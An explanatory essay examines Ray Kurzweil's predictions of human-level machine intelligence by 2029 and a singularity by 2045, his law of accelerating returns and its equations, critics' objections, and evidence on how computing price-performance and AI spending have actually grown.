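# Ray Kurzweil's case for human-level machine intelligence, and the critics who say organisms are not machines

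## What did Kurzweil predict about machine intelligence, and when?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer born in New York in 1948, is best known for predicting that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that people will merge with those machines around 2045, an event he calls the singularity. He has held to the first date since 1999 and the second since 2005. Both predictions rest on an argument about exponential growth in computing and an assumption that engineers can build a mind. Critics have attacked both the argument and the assumption.

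Kurzweil came to forecasting from engineering. As a teenager he wrote a program that found patterns in Chopin and Mozart and used them to compose new melodies. In 1965 he went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research. In the 1970s he led the development of software that could read printed letters in any ordinary typeface. He explained the method to Spicer (2009) in *Ray Kurzweil Interview*, an oral history for the Computer History Museum. The program looked for features that stay the same however a letter is drawn. A capital A, for example, has a closed loop at the top, an opening that faces downward and a crossbar between them. In 1976 Kurzweil built the software into a reading machine for blind people. According to the author's note to his *Scientific American* article *The Coming Merging of Mind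 and Machine*, his teams also built the first large-vocabulary speech recognition system on the market. He told Spicer that speech was the harder problem, because pictures of the sound of the same word can look completely different when two people say it. He came to regard pattern recognition as the heart of human intelligence, and he later built his account of the brain on that idea.

Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012 to work on machine learning and language. By the time Thompson (2017) interviewed him for *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders, and artificial intelligence ethics*, his group there was producing the short replies that Gmail suggests to users. The jacket of his book *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) gives his title as Principal Researcher and AI Visionary. He told Thompson that he worked out the theory of technological growth behind his forecasts to time his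 own projects, so that he could start them a few years before they became feasible.

### The books, 1990 to 2024

Most of Kurzweil's forecasts refer to the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Turing did not specify details such as who should judge or for how long.

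In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil argued that machines more intelligent than people are possible in principle. Evolution is so slow that he gave it an IQ barely above zero, yet it produced the human brain, and he saw no reason why the brain could not produce something more intelligent than itself. In *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of that book, he expected success to come in four levels rather than on a single day. At level 1, which he thought computers had already reached, separate programs match people in narrow areas such as chess or diagnosis. At level 2, which he expected around 2000, people rely on such programs for a wide variety of tasks. Level 3 begins when a single system arguably passes the full Turing test but experts dispute the method. He expected the first reports of this between 2000 and 2010, followed by decades of controversy. At level 4, which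 he expected between 2020 and 2070, no reasonable person who knows the field doubts that computers can pass.

That is a fifty-year window, and Kurzweil added that his guess might prove no better than Turing's, which was the year 2000. In 2017 he recalled a narrower range, telling Thompson that his first book had put the date between the early 2020s and the late 2030s.

Kurzweil had narrowed the window considerably by June 1995, when he gave a talk framed as a look back from the year 2030. In *Turing's Prophecy*, the published version, Kurzweil (2001) estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected a standard personal computer to reach the resulting 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second by 2020. In the story, a project to scan the brain's wiring then supplies the design,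 and by 2020 few people doubt that computers will reach human levels of intelligence by 2030. The story also has a Texas university present a program called TIM in 2011 as the first to pass the Turing test, but AI researchers reject the claim because the judge was a novice and the conversation too short.

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) fixed the date for human-level machine intelligence at 2029. Kurzweil now called the trend behind this prediction the law of accelerating returns. He argued that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He predicted that by 2019 there would be frequent reports of computers passing the Turing test, though not under rigorous conditions. By 2029, machines would pass routinely, but people would still be arguing over whether machine intelligence equals human intelligence.

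*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extended the forecast beyond human-level intelligence. The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, and the novelist Vernor Vinge had popularized its use for runaway technological change in a 1993 essay. Kurzweil uses it for the merging of human and machine intelligence, after which change will be too fast for today's humans to foresee. He predicted this would happen in 2045. In the 2024 book, he stresses that the term is a metaphor, since exponential growth never becomes infinite. It refers to the inability of present-day minds to comprehend so large a shift.

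Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity has a looser basis than his 2029 date. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed his reasoning and found that it rests largely on extrapolating hardware progress, combined with a guess about how much machine computation would disrupt human society. There is also no agreed test for a singularity, while there is at least the outline of one for human-level conversation.

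In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil focused more on method than dates. He proposed that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles most language and reasoning, is a hierarchy of pattern recognizers, and that machines with the same architecture could match and then exceed it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he kept both dates and updated the evidence. He credits the recent advances to neural networks, programs that learn from examples through layers of simple connected units, and says they flourished only when computing became cheap enough in the mid-2010s. He also describes the merger more specifically, predicting that people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, and that this will have multiplied their intelligence millions of times by 2045.

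### Two meanings of "human level"

For most of this period Kurzweil treated passing the Turing test as the mark of human-level intelligence. He told Thompson that simple language-processing tricks would not get a machine through a valid test, because conversation can draw on the full flexibility of human thought. He said a machine counts as having human intelligence if the judge cannot tell it from a human.

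In June 2024 Kurzweil gave a different definition, describing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can", and said he still expected it by 2029. He was correcting the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent skeptic about near-term forecasts, who had read Kurzweil's interview with the journalist Steven Levy and concluded that he was moving his date to perhaps 2032. In an email that Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil said he had neither revised nor redefined his forecast. He explained that his remark to Levy was about AI writing as well as the best human poets, a higher standard that might take longer to reach. Marcus accepted the correction and stood by his own prediction that AGI will not arrive by 2029.

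Kurzweil regards the two standards as one forecast, but a machine could meet either without the other. He wrote in 1990 that the technology of the day was already close to passing a Turing test if the judges were naive and had little time, yet nobody would have called those programs generally intelligent. A machine could also fail the test by being too capable. Kurzweil points out that a program that solved any mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it wasn't human, so a machine that passes will have to hide much of what it can do. He infers that by the time a machine passes a valid test, AI will have far surpassed the best humans in most fields.

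It would also be easier to agree on whether a machine had passed a Turing test than on whether it had met the AGI standard. Two people can write down the rules of a Turing test in advance, as Kurzweil did for a wager with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. "Any cognitive task" doesn't specify the tasks, so a skeptic needs to find only one that educated people can do and the machine can't, and people can dispute which tasks count. But the AGI standard requires only an educated person's competence, and the machine doesn't have to pretend to be human.

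| Year of claim | Where he made it | What he forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | *The Age of Intelligent Machines* | Computers pass the Turing test beyond reasonable dispute | 2020–2070 |
| 1995 | *Turing's Prophecy* (talk) | A personal computer matches the brain's computing capacity | 2020 |
| | | Human-level intelligence | By 2030 |
| 1999 | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | A $1,000 computer matches the brain | About 2020 |
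| | | Machines pass the Turing test | By 2029 |
| 2005 | *The Singularity Is Near* | A $1,000 computer matches the brain | About 2020 |
| | | Machines pass the Turing test | By 2029 |
| | | The singularity | 2045 |
| 2009 | Interview with Spicer | $1,000 of computing matches the brain | By 2019 |
| | | Hardware and software to simulate human intelligence | By 2029 |
| 2024 | *The Singularity Is Nearer* | Machines pass the Turing test | By 2029 |
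| | | The singularity | 2045 |
| 2024 | Email to Marcus | AGI: any cognitive task an educated human can do | By 2029 |

Kurzweil has kept 2029 as his date for human-level machine intelligence since 1999. When Spicer misremembered it as 2039, Kurzweil immediately corrected him. But Kurzweil's description of what machines will achieve that year has varied, from passing a conversational test to simulating human intelligence to performing every cognitive task competently.

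### How the dates were received

Reviewers disagreed about Kurzweil's new book in 1999. The Christian Science Monitor's critic wrote in *'Human' machines* that readers should take his predictions "very" seriously, citing his record in the 1990 book. The philosopher John Searle was unimpressed, describing the new book in The New York Review of Books as an extended reflection on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil conceded that chips would hit physical limits around 2020 but relied on the law of accelerating returns to guarantee a successor technology. Searle remarked that Kurzweil had invented this law himself.

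AI researchers were even more doubtful, if Kurzweil's account is right. He told Thompson that Stanford's AI department held a conference in response to the 1999 book, where the consensus was that human-level AI was hundreds of years away and a quarter of the attendees thought it would never come. He was recalling this eighteen years later, and in the same answer he misstated the range from his first book, so the exact figures may be inaccurate.

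The 2005 book met similar resistance. The physicist Paul Davies, reviewing it in *Nature*, enjoyed the speculation but advised taking it with "a huge dose of salt". At a Dartmouth conference in 2006, again by Kurzweil's account, the consensus among researchers was that human-level machine intelligence was fifty years away, while he predicted twenty-three. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined estimate was around 2060, but reports that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus had come to match his prediction of 2029.

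### The argument in four steps

Kurzweil has made essentially the same case since the mid-1990s, and he summarized most of it for Spicer. It consists of four main claims.

1. **Information technology improves exponentially.** The amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, its price-performance, keeps doubling, and it has done so through changes of hardware from electromechanical calculators to silicon chips. People underestimate the result because intuition is linear: thirty equal steps lead to thirty, while thirty doublings lead to about a billion.
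2. **Computing will therefore match the brain.** Kurzweil puts the requirement for simulating a whole brain at about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. In 2009 he expected $1,000 to buy that much by 2019, and far more by 2029.
3. **Study of the brain will supply the methods.** Fast hardware does nothing without the right software. Brain scanners improve exponentially too, he argues, so by 2029 researchers will understand the brain well enough to recreate its basic algorithms in machines.
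4. **Nothing about living things stands in the way.** The brain is a physical system, and engineers can reproduce what it does in other materials. Kurzweil called it a "proven design" in his 1995 talk, meaning that nature has already shown that such a thing can work.

Kurzweil told Spicer that the hardware forecast was "pretty non-controversial" and that software was the more interesting question. Measurements can help assess progress in both, and a forecast that missed its date could still come true later. In 2002 the biochemist Michael Denton raised a more basic objection to Kurzweil's case, that organisms have some property that intelligence requires and machines cannot have. If he is right, no amount of additional computing would give machines human-level intelligence, by 2029 or any other date.

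## What is the law of accelerating returns, and how does he argue for it?

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns claims that evolutionary processes speed up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. According to the law, the "returns" of such a process, including its speed and cost-effectiveness, grow exponentially. Kurzweil regards the evolution of technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The first step of his argument, that information technology improves exponentially, is one case of the law, which he set out in detail in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001).

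Kurzweil gives examples from biological evolution and technology. DNA kept a record of which designs had worked, so later evolution could build on them. Once the basic animal body plans existed, organs such as the brain could develop quickly. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now they use computers to work out many of the details of the next generation.

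Kurzweil adds a second feedback loop. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. He calls this double exponential growth.

He says that "order" grows in all these cases, and he defines order as information that fits a purpose. The purpose is survival in biological evolution, and it might be profit in a program that evolves stock market strategies. Order in this sense has no common unit, so the evidence for the law has to come from things people can count, mainly the price of computation and the dates of important events.

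### S-curves and successive technologies

Kurzweil expects computing as a whole to keep improving exponentially because a new technology takes over each time an old one reaches its limits. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then explosive growth, then a leveling off. He applied this to Moore's law, and in 2001 expected it to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide.

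By his count this had already happened four times, as computing moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. He describes one of these changes in *Celebrating* (2020), a collection of essays marking fifteen years since *The Singularity Is Near*. Engineers spent the 1950s shrinking vacuum tubes, until they couldn't make them any smaller and still keep a vacuum inside. By about 1960 transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. Kurzweil thinks this is typical, because research money goes into possible replacements as a technology matures. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

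Four successful changes of technology are decent evidence that investors and engineers look for a successor in time, but not that there will always be one to find, since that depends on physics as well as money.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who specializes in forecasting, argues that the succession itself must level off. He points out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) that a series of small S-curves can form a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. An S-curve also looks exponential at first. The standard mathematical version doesn't differ from an exponential by 15 percent until it reaches about 13 percent of its ceiling. Growth that still looks exponential could therefore have a ceiling only about seven times today's level.

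Kurzweil accepts that there is a ceiling, set by the capacity of matter and energy to compute, but he calculates that it will not constrain growth this century. Modis estimates ceilings by fitting curves to past data, a method that can go badly wrong. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent of the population within ten years, but by 2022 most people there were online.

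### The equations

Kurzweil's mathematical model of computing uses two quantities. V is computing power per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that new knowledge arrives in proportion to computing power:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Here a and b are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW, so the more knowledge there is, the faster it grows. W therefore grows exponentially, as e<sup>abt</sup>, and V grows with it.

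He then adds the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumes that they also grow exponentially, as e<sup>ct</sup>. New knowledge accumulates in proportion to N times V, which gives dW/dt = abe<sup>ct</sup>W. The growth rate of W, previously constant, now rises exponentially, so W grows as exp[(ab/c)e<sup>ct</sup>], a double exponential.

The 2001 essay states this result incorrectly. Its formula simplifies to a constant raised to the power t<sup>2</sup>, which grows faster than an exponential but slower than a double exponential. Kurzweil gave the correct solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book.

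As evidence for the double exponential, he reports that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001. The curve he fitted to these data bends only gently, because its growth rate takes about 57 years to double. If the curve is extended, $1,000 buys computing power equal to the brain's in about 2023, but that date depends on whether prices have followed the curve.

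Kurzweil's own figures conflict with this model. If the growth rate is proportional to N, a thousand times the resources should produce a thousand times the growth rate. In *The Singularity Is Near* he writes that the computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than $1 trillion in annual revenue, and that research budgets rose comparably. Yet the doubling time fell only from three years to one. The growth rate therefore tripled, so most of the extra effort must have gone into something other than speeding up progress.

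### What if ideas get harder to find?

One explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Suppose each advance makes the next a little harder, so that a given amount of computing power yields less new knowledge as W increases. The equation becomes

dW/dt = abW<sup>1−k</sup>

where k is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder. If resources stay fixed, W eventually grows as t<sup>1/k</sup>, which is a power of time and no longer an exponential. With k = 0.5, for example, knowledge grows as the square of time. Growth can still be fast, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

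The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues tried to measure this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing the growth of various industries, products and firms with the number of researchers needed to produce it. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of the paper, said research productivity in semiconductors was falling by about 6.8 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues found rising effort and falling productivity in every case they studied. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up study in 2020 extended the finding beyond the United States.

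A fall of 6.8 percent a year means that each two-year doubling of chip density took about 15 percent more research effort than the previous one, which corresponds to a k of about 0.2. Even a k this small greatly slows growth over several decades. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about a millionfold in forty years. If it started at the same rate but with k = 0.2 and a fixed number of researchers, it would grow only about 760-fold.

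Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary from an economics think tank, questions whether the result should surprise anyone. By its figures, chips had become about 32 million times denser since 1970, and the next doubling needed 25 times as many researchers as the first. But that doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first, so each researcher was adding far more than before.

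This is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but it doesn't support Kurzweil's equation. With k = 0.2, a researcher's contribution does grow as knowledge (W) accumulates, but only in proportion to W<sup>0.8</sup>. Exponential growth with fixed resources requires it to grow in proportion to W.

Knowledge can still grow exponentially if resources keep growing. If resources grow as e<sup>ct</sup> and ideas get harder at rate k, knowledge eventually grows at an ordinary exponential rate of c/k. Kurzweil expected growing investment to raise the rate of exponential growth, but the evidence on chips suggests that it was needed just to keep that growth going.

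Bloom and colleagues found falling productivity in other fields as well, so it would not be enough for Kurzweil to reply that Moore's law is only one S-curve and was bound to run into diminishing returns. His better reply, in the 2005 book, is that machines will take over innovation and so remove the limit set by human minds. This could make research effort grow very quickly, but it can't explain what sustained the growth of computing before machines could do the research.

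| New knowledge arrives in proportion to | How knowledge grows |
|---|---|
| W<sup>1−k</sup>, with fixed resources | As a power of time, t<sup>1/k</sup> |
| W<sup>1−k</sup>, with exponentially growing resources | Exponentially, at rate c/k |
| W, with fixed resources | Exponentially |
| W, with exponentially growing resources | Double exponentially |
| W<sup>p</sup>, where p is greater than 1 | To infinity by a finite date |

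In his appendix, Kurzweil considers the last three cases, but not an exponent below 1. He rejects the last of the three because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and calls this conservative because separate innovations multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit and a better algorithm each double speed, for example, together they quadruple it.

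The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the same idea two years before Kurzweil's essay. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, which leads to infinite growth by a finite date. He then called this "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger body of knowledge can take more computation. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, later raised a related objection, the "complexity brake", about research on the brain.

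### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil also applies the law to technology as a whole. He claims that progress in the 21st century will equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He measures progress by paradigm shifts, or fundamental changes in technical approach, and says their rate doubles every decade.

Suppose progress runs at twice the 2000 rate in the first decade of the century, and the rate doubles each decade after that. Measured at the 2000 rate, the first decade contains 20 years of progress, the second 40, the third 80, and the tenth 10,240. The total for the century is 20,460 years.

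This method applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years of progress. The same shortcut affects his claim that a century of progress would fit into 25 calendar years. With smooth growth, it would take about 30. Kurzweil used the 25-year figure against a Nobel laureate who had said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed about the amount of progress required but expected it by about 2026.

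These corrections matter much less than the doubling time. If the rate of progress doubled every twenty years instead of every ten, Kurzweil's method would give 1,240 years of progress for the century. His conclusion follows directly from the ten-year doubling time, so it can be no more reliable than the evidence for that figure.

Kurzweil's best example of the exponential view is the Human Genome Project. In 1990, he says, biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and skeptics expected the rest to take a century or more. The project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. This is good evidence that people can underestimate exponential growth in a technology they know well. But sequencing is a single technology with a measurable output, so its success is weak evidence of how fast technology as a whole is advancing.

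### The chart of milestones

For the longer history, Kurzweil relies on the "Countdown to Singularity" chart in *The Singularity Is Near*. It covers events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step represents a tenfold change. About two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, while fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The points fall close to a straight line.

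Kurzweil had used the same history to answer the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who objected that evolution has always been very slow. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that evolution's first steps took billions of years, the main body plans tens of millions, and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands.

In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the line on Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before his book came out. When Drum extended the line to August 2005, it implied that world-changing inventions should be arriving about once a week.

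The writer Kevin Kelly took this further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. He argued that such a chart shows a singularity at the present no matter when someone draws it. A person making one in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then.

The reason is that the chart measures time back from the present. A straight line like Kurzweil's means that the gap after each event is a roughly constant fraction of the time between that event and the present. In Modis's list of milestones, for example, the gap between the printing press and the industrial revolution is 316 years, about 59 percent of the 539 years from the printing press to 2000. The gaps must therefore shrink toward zero as events approach the present.

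Kelly overstates the point slightly. The slope does contain some information, because the line would be flat if milestones had arrived at a steady pace. But the chart doesn't support a doubling of progress every decade. On the chart's straight line, the gap between events halves whenever the time left before the present halves. Starting a billion years ago, the first halving took 500 million years.

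Kurzweil replied to Drum by email and then to Kelly in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006). He said that extending a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis is invalid, and that forecasting requires ordinary calendar time on the horizontal axis and reasons to think the technology won't reach a limit. He pointed to a different chart in the book, which shows how quickly people adopted successive communication technologies. He wrote that the milestone charts were meant only to show past acceleration.

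This answers both Drum's extrapolation and Kelly's claim that the chart implies a singularity now. It also means that Kurzweil can't use the milestone chart to date the singularity. Kelly had also argued that an exponential curve has no special moment at which it takes off. Kurzweil agreed that the curve looks the same everywhere but said that its effects differ from point to point. When the Internet's precursor grew from 10,000 to 20,000 connected computers, only a few thousand scientists cared, but a doubling from 10 million to 20 million had far greater consequences.

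Neither reply deals with how the milestones were chosen, which is a more serious problem. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil defended the choice by saying that he had combined fifteen lists, from sources including the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. He also reproduced 28 "canonical" milestones that Modis had obtained by grouping the events.

Modis collected the data himself, and he describes them as weak. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One came without dates, so Modis supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. A third was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. Most lists covered only part of the history, so specialists gave extra weight to events in their own fields.

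Even fifteen independent lists could share a bias, because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Modis thinks this alone might explain why milestones seem to crowd together near the present. He mentions someone telling him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wonders whether anyone will remember Facebook in a thousand years.

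Modis also fitted curves to the milestones to predict when the next ones would come. An exponential curve put them in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinite change by about 2022. An S-curve put the next one in 2033. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reported that the milestones predicted by the exponential had not appeared. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet. If he is right, that milestone came later than the exponential curve predicted, but before the 2033 date from his own S-curve.

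## Have computing and AI kept to his curves?

Computing has kept getting exponentially cheaper since Kurzweil drew his curves, but more slowly than they projected. Progress in AI has recently sped up, helped by a steep rise in spending. Kurzweil invited this kind of test when he wrote in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) that the graphs in *The Singularity Is Near* "are themselves predictions", because they imply that the trends will continue.

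### The price-performance chart

His most important graph shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy at each date since about 1900. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so growth at a constant exponential rate appears as a straight line, and growth at a rising rate curves upward. STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a lecture transcript from Stanford, explains that he chose this measure because people buy computation, and only chipmakers care how many transistors deliver it.

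Each dot on the chart is a machine that led its era in price-performance. In *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), Steve Jurvetson, the investor who updates the chart, mentions one that processed the 1890 US census, another that broke the German Enigma cipher in World War II, and a third that predicted Eisenhower's election as president. The dots cover all five technologies he counts, from mechanical devices to integrated circuits.

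For the 2024 book, Kurzweil redrew the chart to start in 1939, with the first programmable computers. He reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the 2005 book came out. Over 18 years, that is a doubling roughly every 16 months. Jurvetson gives a faster rate, a doubling every year for the past 35 years, which would be a gain of about 262,000 times over the same 18 years.

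### Independent measurements

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* collects several measurements of the same trend by other researchers, who used different machines and definitions. The economist William Nordhaus estimated the cost of a standard set of operations back to the age of hand calculation. AI Impacts reads his graph as showing that computing power per dollar rose tenfold about every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, faster than Kurzweil's recent rate.

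In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, found slower growth. Instructions per second per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years. The same increase took 7.7 years for floating-point operations, the arithmetic on decimal numbers that scientific computing and AI depend on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later studied graphics processors, the chips that most AI developers adopted. It found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years for those released between 2006 and 2021.

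These doubling times may look similar, but the differences become enormous over 20 years.

| Series | Doubling time in years | Gain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jurvetson, past 35 years | 1.00 | 1,050,000 times |
| Nordhaus, 1980s and 1990s | 1.20 | 100,000 times |
| Kurzweil, 2005 to about 2023 | 1.34 | 31,000 times |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, instructions | 1.69 | 3,700 times |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, floating-point operations | 2.32 | 400 times |
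| Epoch AI, graphics processors | 2.46 | 280 times |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of period. In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers could run a chip faster each time they shrank its transistors, without making it hotter. That stopped working in the mid-2000s. The choice of machines matters too. Kurzweil plots the best machine available at each date and moves to a new type of chip whenever one takes the lead, while Epoch AI followed a single type. His method is right for a theory about successive technologies, but it also gives him more freedom in choosing the data, especially when new chips gain speed by doing less precise arithmetic.

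*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that doubling times of two to three years are a poor guide to the future. It adds a 2023 graphics card, the AMD RX 7600, to Kurzweil's original plot and finds the century-long trend essentially intact. The card listed at $269 and could perform almost 22 trillion operations per second, so $1,000 bought about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second.

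Kurzweil's fitted curve reaches about 10<sup>16</sup> by then, more than a hundred times as much. That gap is easy to miss on the chart because price-performance rose by about 17 powers of ten from 1939 to 2023, so a hundredfold shortfall takes up only about an eighth of the height. The chart is good evidence that exponential growth has lasted, but a poor way to tell whether it has kept to his schedule. *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay on Substack, finds the same shortfall in Kurzweil's own data, which fall two powers of ten below the 2023 projection.

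At Kurzweil's recent rate, closing a hundredfold gap would take about nine years from 2023, or until 2032. With a doubling time of two and a half years, it would take until about 2040.

### A brain's worth of computing by 2019

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* gives two 2019 prices for computing power equal to the brain's, which may be why secondary accounts differ. The chapter on 2019 describes "a $4,000 computing device (in 1999 dollars)", while the timeline at the back of the book gives $1,000. In 2019 money, these are about $6,100 and $1,500. Both prices are for 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for the brain.

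Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card with a starting list price of $999 that was still on sale in 2019, is a fair comparison. It could perform about 13.4 trillion operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers. Its specialized circuits for neural networks reached about 108 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 430 trillion with 4-bit integers, which can take only sixteen values. This table shows how many times more computing power the prediction required than each budget would have bought, ignoring the cost of the rest of the computer.

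| Budget in 2019 | 32-bit | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $999, one card | 1,500 times | 190 times | 46 times |
| $1,535 ($1,000 in 1999 dollars) | 970 times | 120 times | 30 times |
| $6,140 ($4,000 in 1999 dollars) | 240 times | 30 times | 8 times |

The prediction failed on every version. Low precision is still a reasonable standard, because Kurzweil's estimate counts signals crossing the connections between neurons, and nobody thinks each signal needs 32-bit arithmetic. With the higher price and the lowest precision, he was only about three doublings short.

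Hardware at about that price still fell short of Kurzweil's prediction in 2025. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released that January, had a list price of $1,999, close to $1,000 in 1999 money. It performed about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second, short by a factor of about 190. At 4-bit precision it performed roughly 1,700 trillion, short by a factor of about 12.

Kurzweil was right, however, on the more general point that computing would improve well beyond the industry's plans. When the economist John Quiggin reviewed the 2005 book, those plans covered two or three more generations of chips, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain in computing power. If Kurzweil's 11,200-fold figure for price-performance is even roughly correct, the actual gain was far larger. Much of it came from replacing processors that do a few things at a time with ones that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Kurzweil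 saw this change coming, and noted in the 2010 essay that the brain is massively parallel and that digital systems were rapidly moving the same way.

### Was the growth ever doubly exponential?

Kurzweil's predicted dates for hardware depended on the rate of growth increasing. One objection is that this acceleration came from how he fitted his curves. Some of his graphs of computer cost and transistor size combine many points from the era of silicon chips with a single point from long before it, when growth followed a different trend. A flexible curve that has to pass through the old point bends sharply downward in the past, and the same formula then makes it bend upward in the future.

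This is a good reason to distrust those graphs, but it doesn't refute the main price-performance chart. Kurzweil's original version had 49 machines spread over the 20th century, including many from before the integrated circuit, and no single point produces the bend.

The bend could still come from a single break in the trend rather than doubly exponential growth. Nordhaus found a major break around World War II, with slow progress before it and fast progress after. A shallow straight line followed by a steep one looks much like a smooth upward curve, especially when the dots are scattered. But the two patterns lead to different forecasts, because the line after a single break should continue at the same slope, while a doubly exponential curve should keep getting steeper.

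Kurzweil's 2010 essay couldn't settle whether computing had kept to his curve. He described computing's growth as "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential" over 110 years and extended the graph from 2002 to 2008. But on his fitted curve, the growth rate should rise by only about 8 percent in six years, which is too little to see among scattered dots. Chipmakers were also racing to beat their industry's road map targets around 2000, which made growth look faster than they could sustain.

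The figures in the 2024 book allow a better test. Kurzweil's 2001 curve implies a doubling time of about 14 months in 2001, falling to 11 months by 2023. At that pace, price-performance should have risen about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, but he reports a rise of 11,200-fold, about a twentieth of that. The average doubling time was 16 months, longer than the curve implies even for 2001, so his figures show no acceleration over this period. In the 2024 book he describes the trend on the logarithmic chart as a roughly straight line, which indicates exponential growth at a roughly constant rate.

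### Cheaper computing and bigger budgets

In his 1990 book, Kurzweil wrote that some of history's most powerful technologies "require only tiny amounts of material resources and electricity". In the 2010 essay, he used this to explain why information technology keeps advancing past the limits that stop other trends, because computing or storing one bit takes almost no resources.

This is true for one bit, but people have responded to cheaper computation by using far more of it. According to the International Energy Agency, data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, roughly as much as Germany. Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) that the agency projected this would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected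 increase. In its *World Energy Outlook*, the agency found that growth was being limited by delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment.

Spending has grown even faster. Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The plans total as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion that the four companies spent in 2025.

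These budgets matter for Kurzweil's argument because the total amount of computing can grow rapidly even if its price falls slowly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of findings from November 2026, estimates from chip sales that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If price-performance doubles every two and a half years, as in the graphics processor series, cheaper chips would account for a factor of about 1.3 a year and higher spending for the remaining factor of 2. At Kurzweil's recent pace, the factors would be about 1.7 and 1.5, so larger budgets would still account for nearly half of the growth.

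Raw operations per second understate recent progress. Epoch AI also found that capacity for running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the same year. Each unit of 8-bit computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much of this work, an improvement that a chart of calculations per dollar doesn't show.

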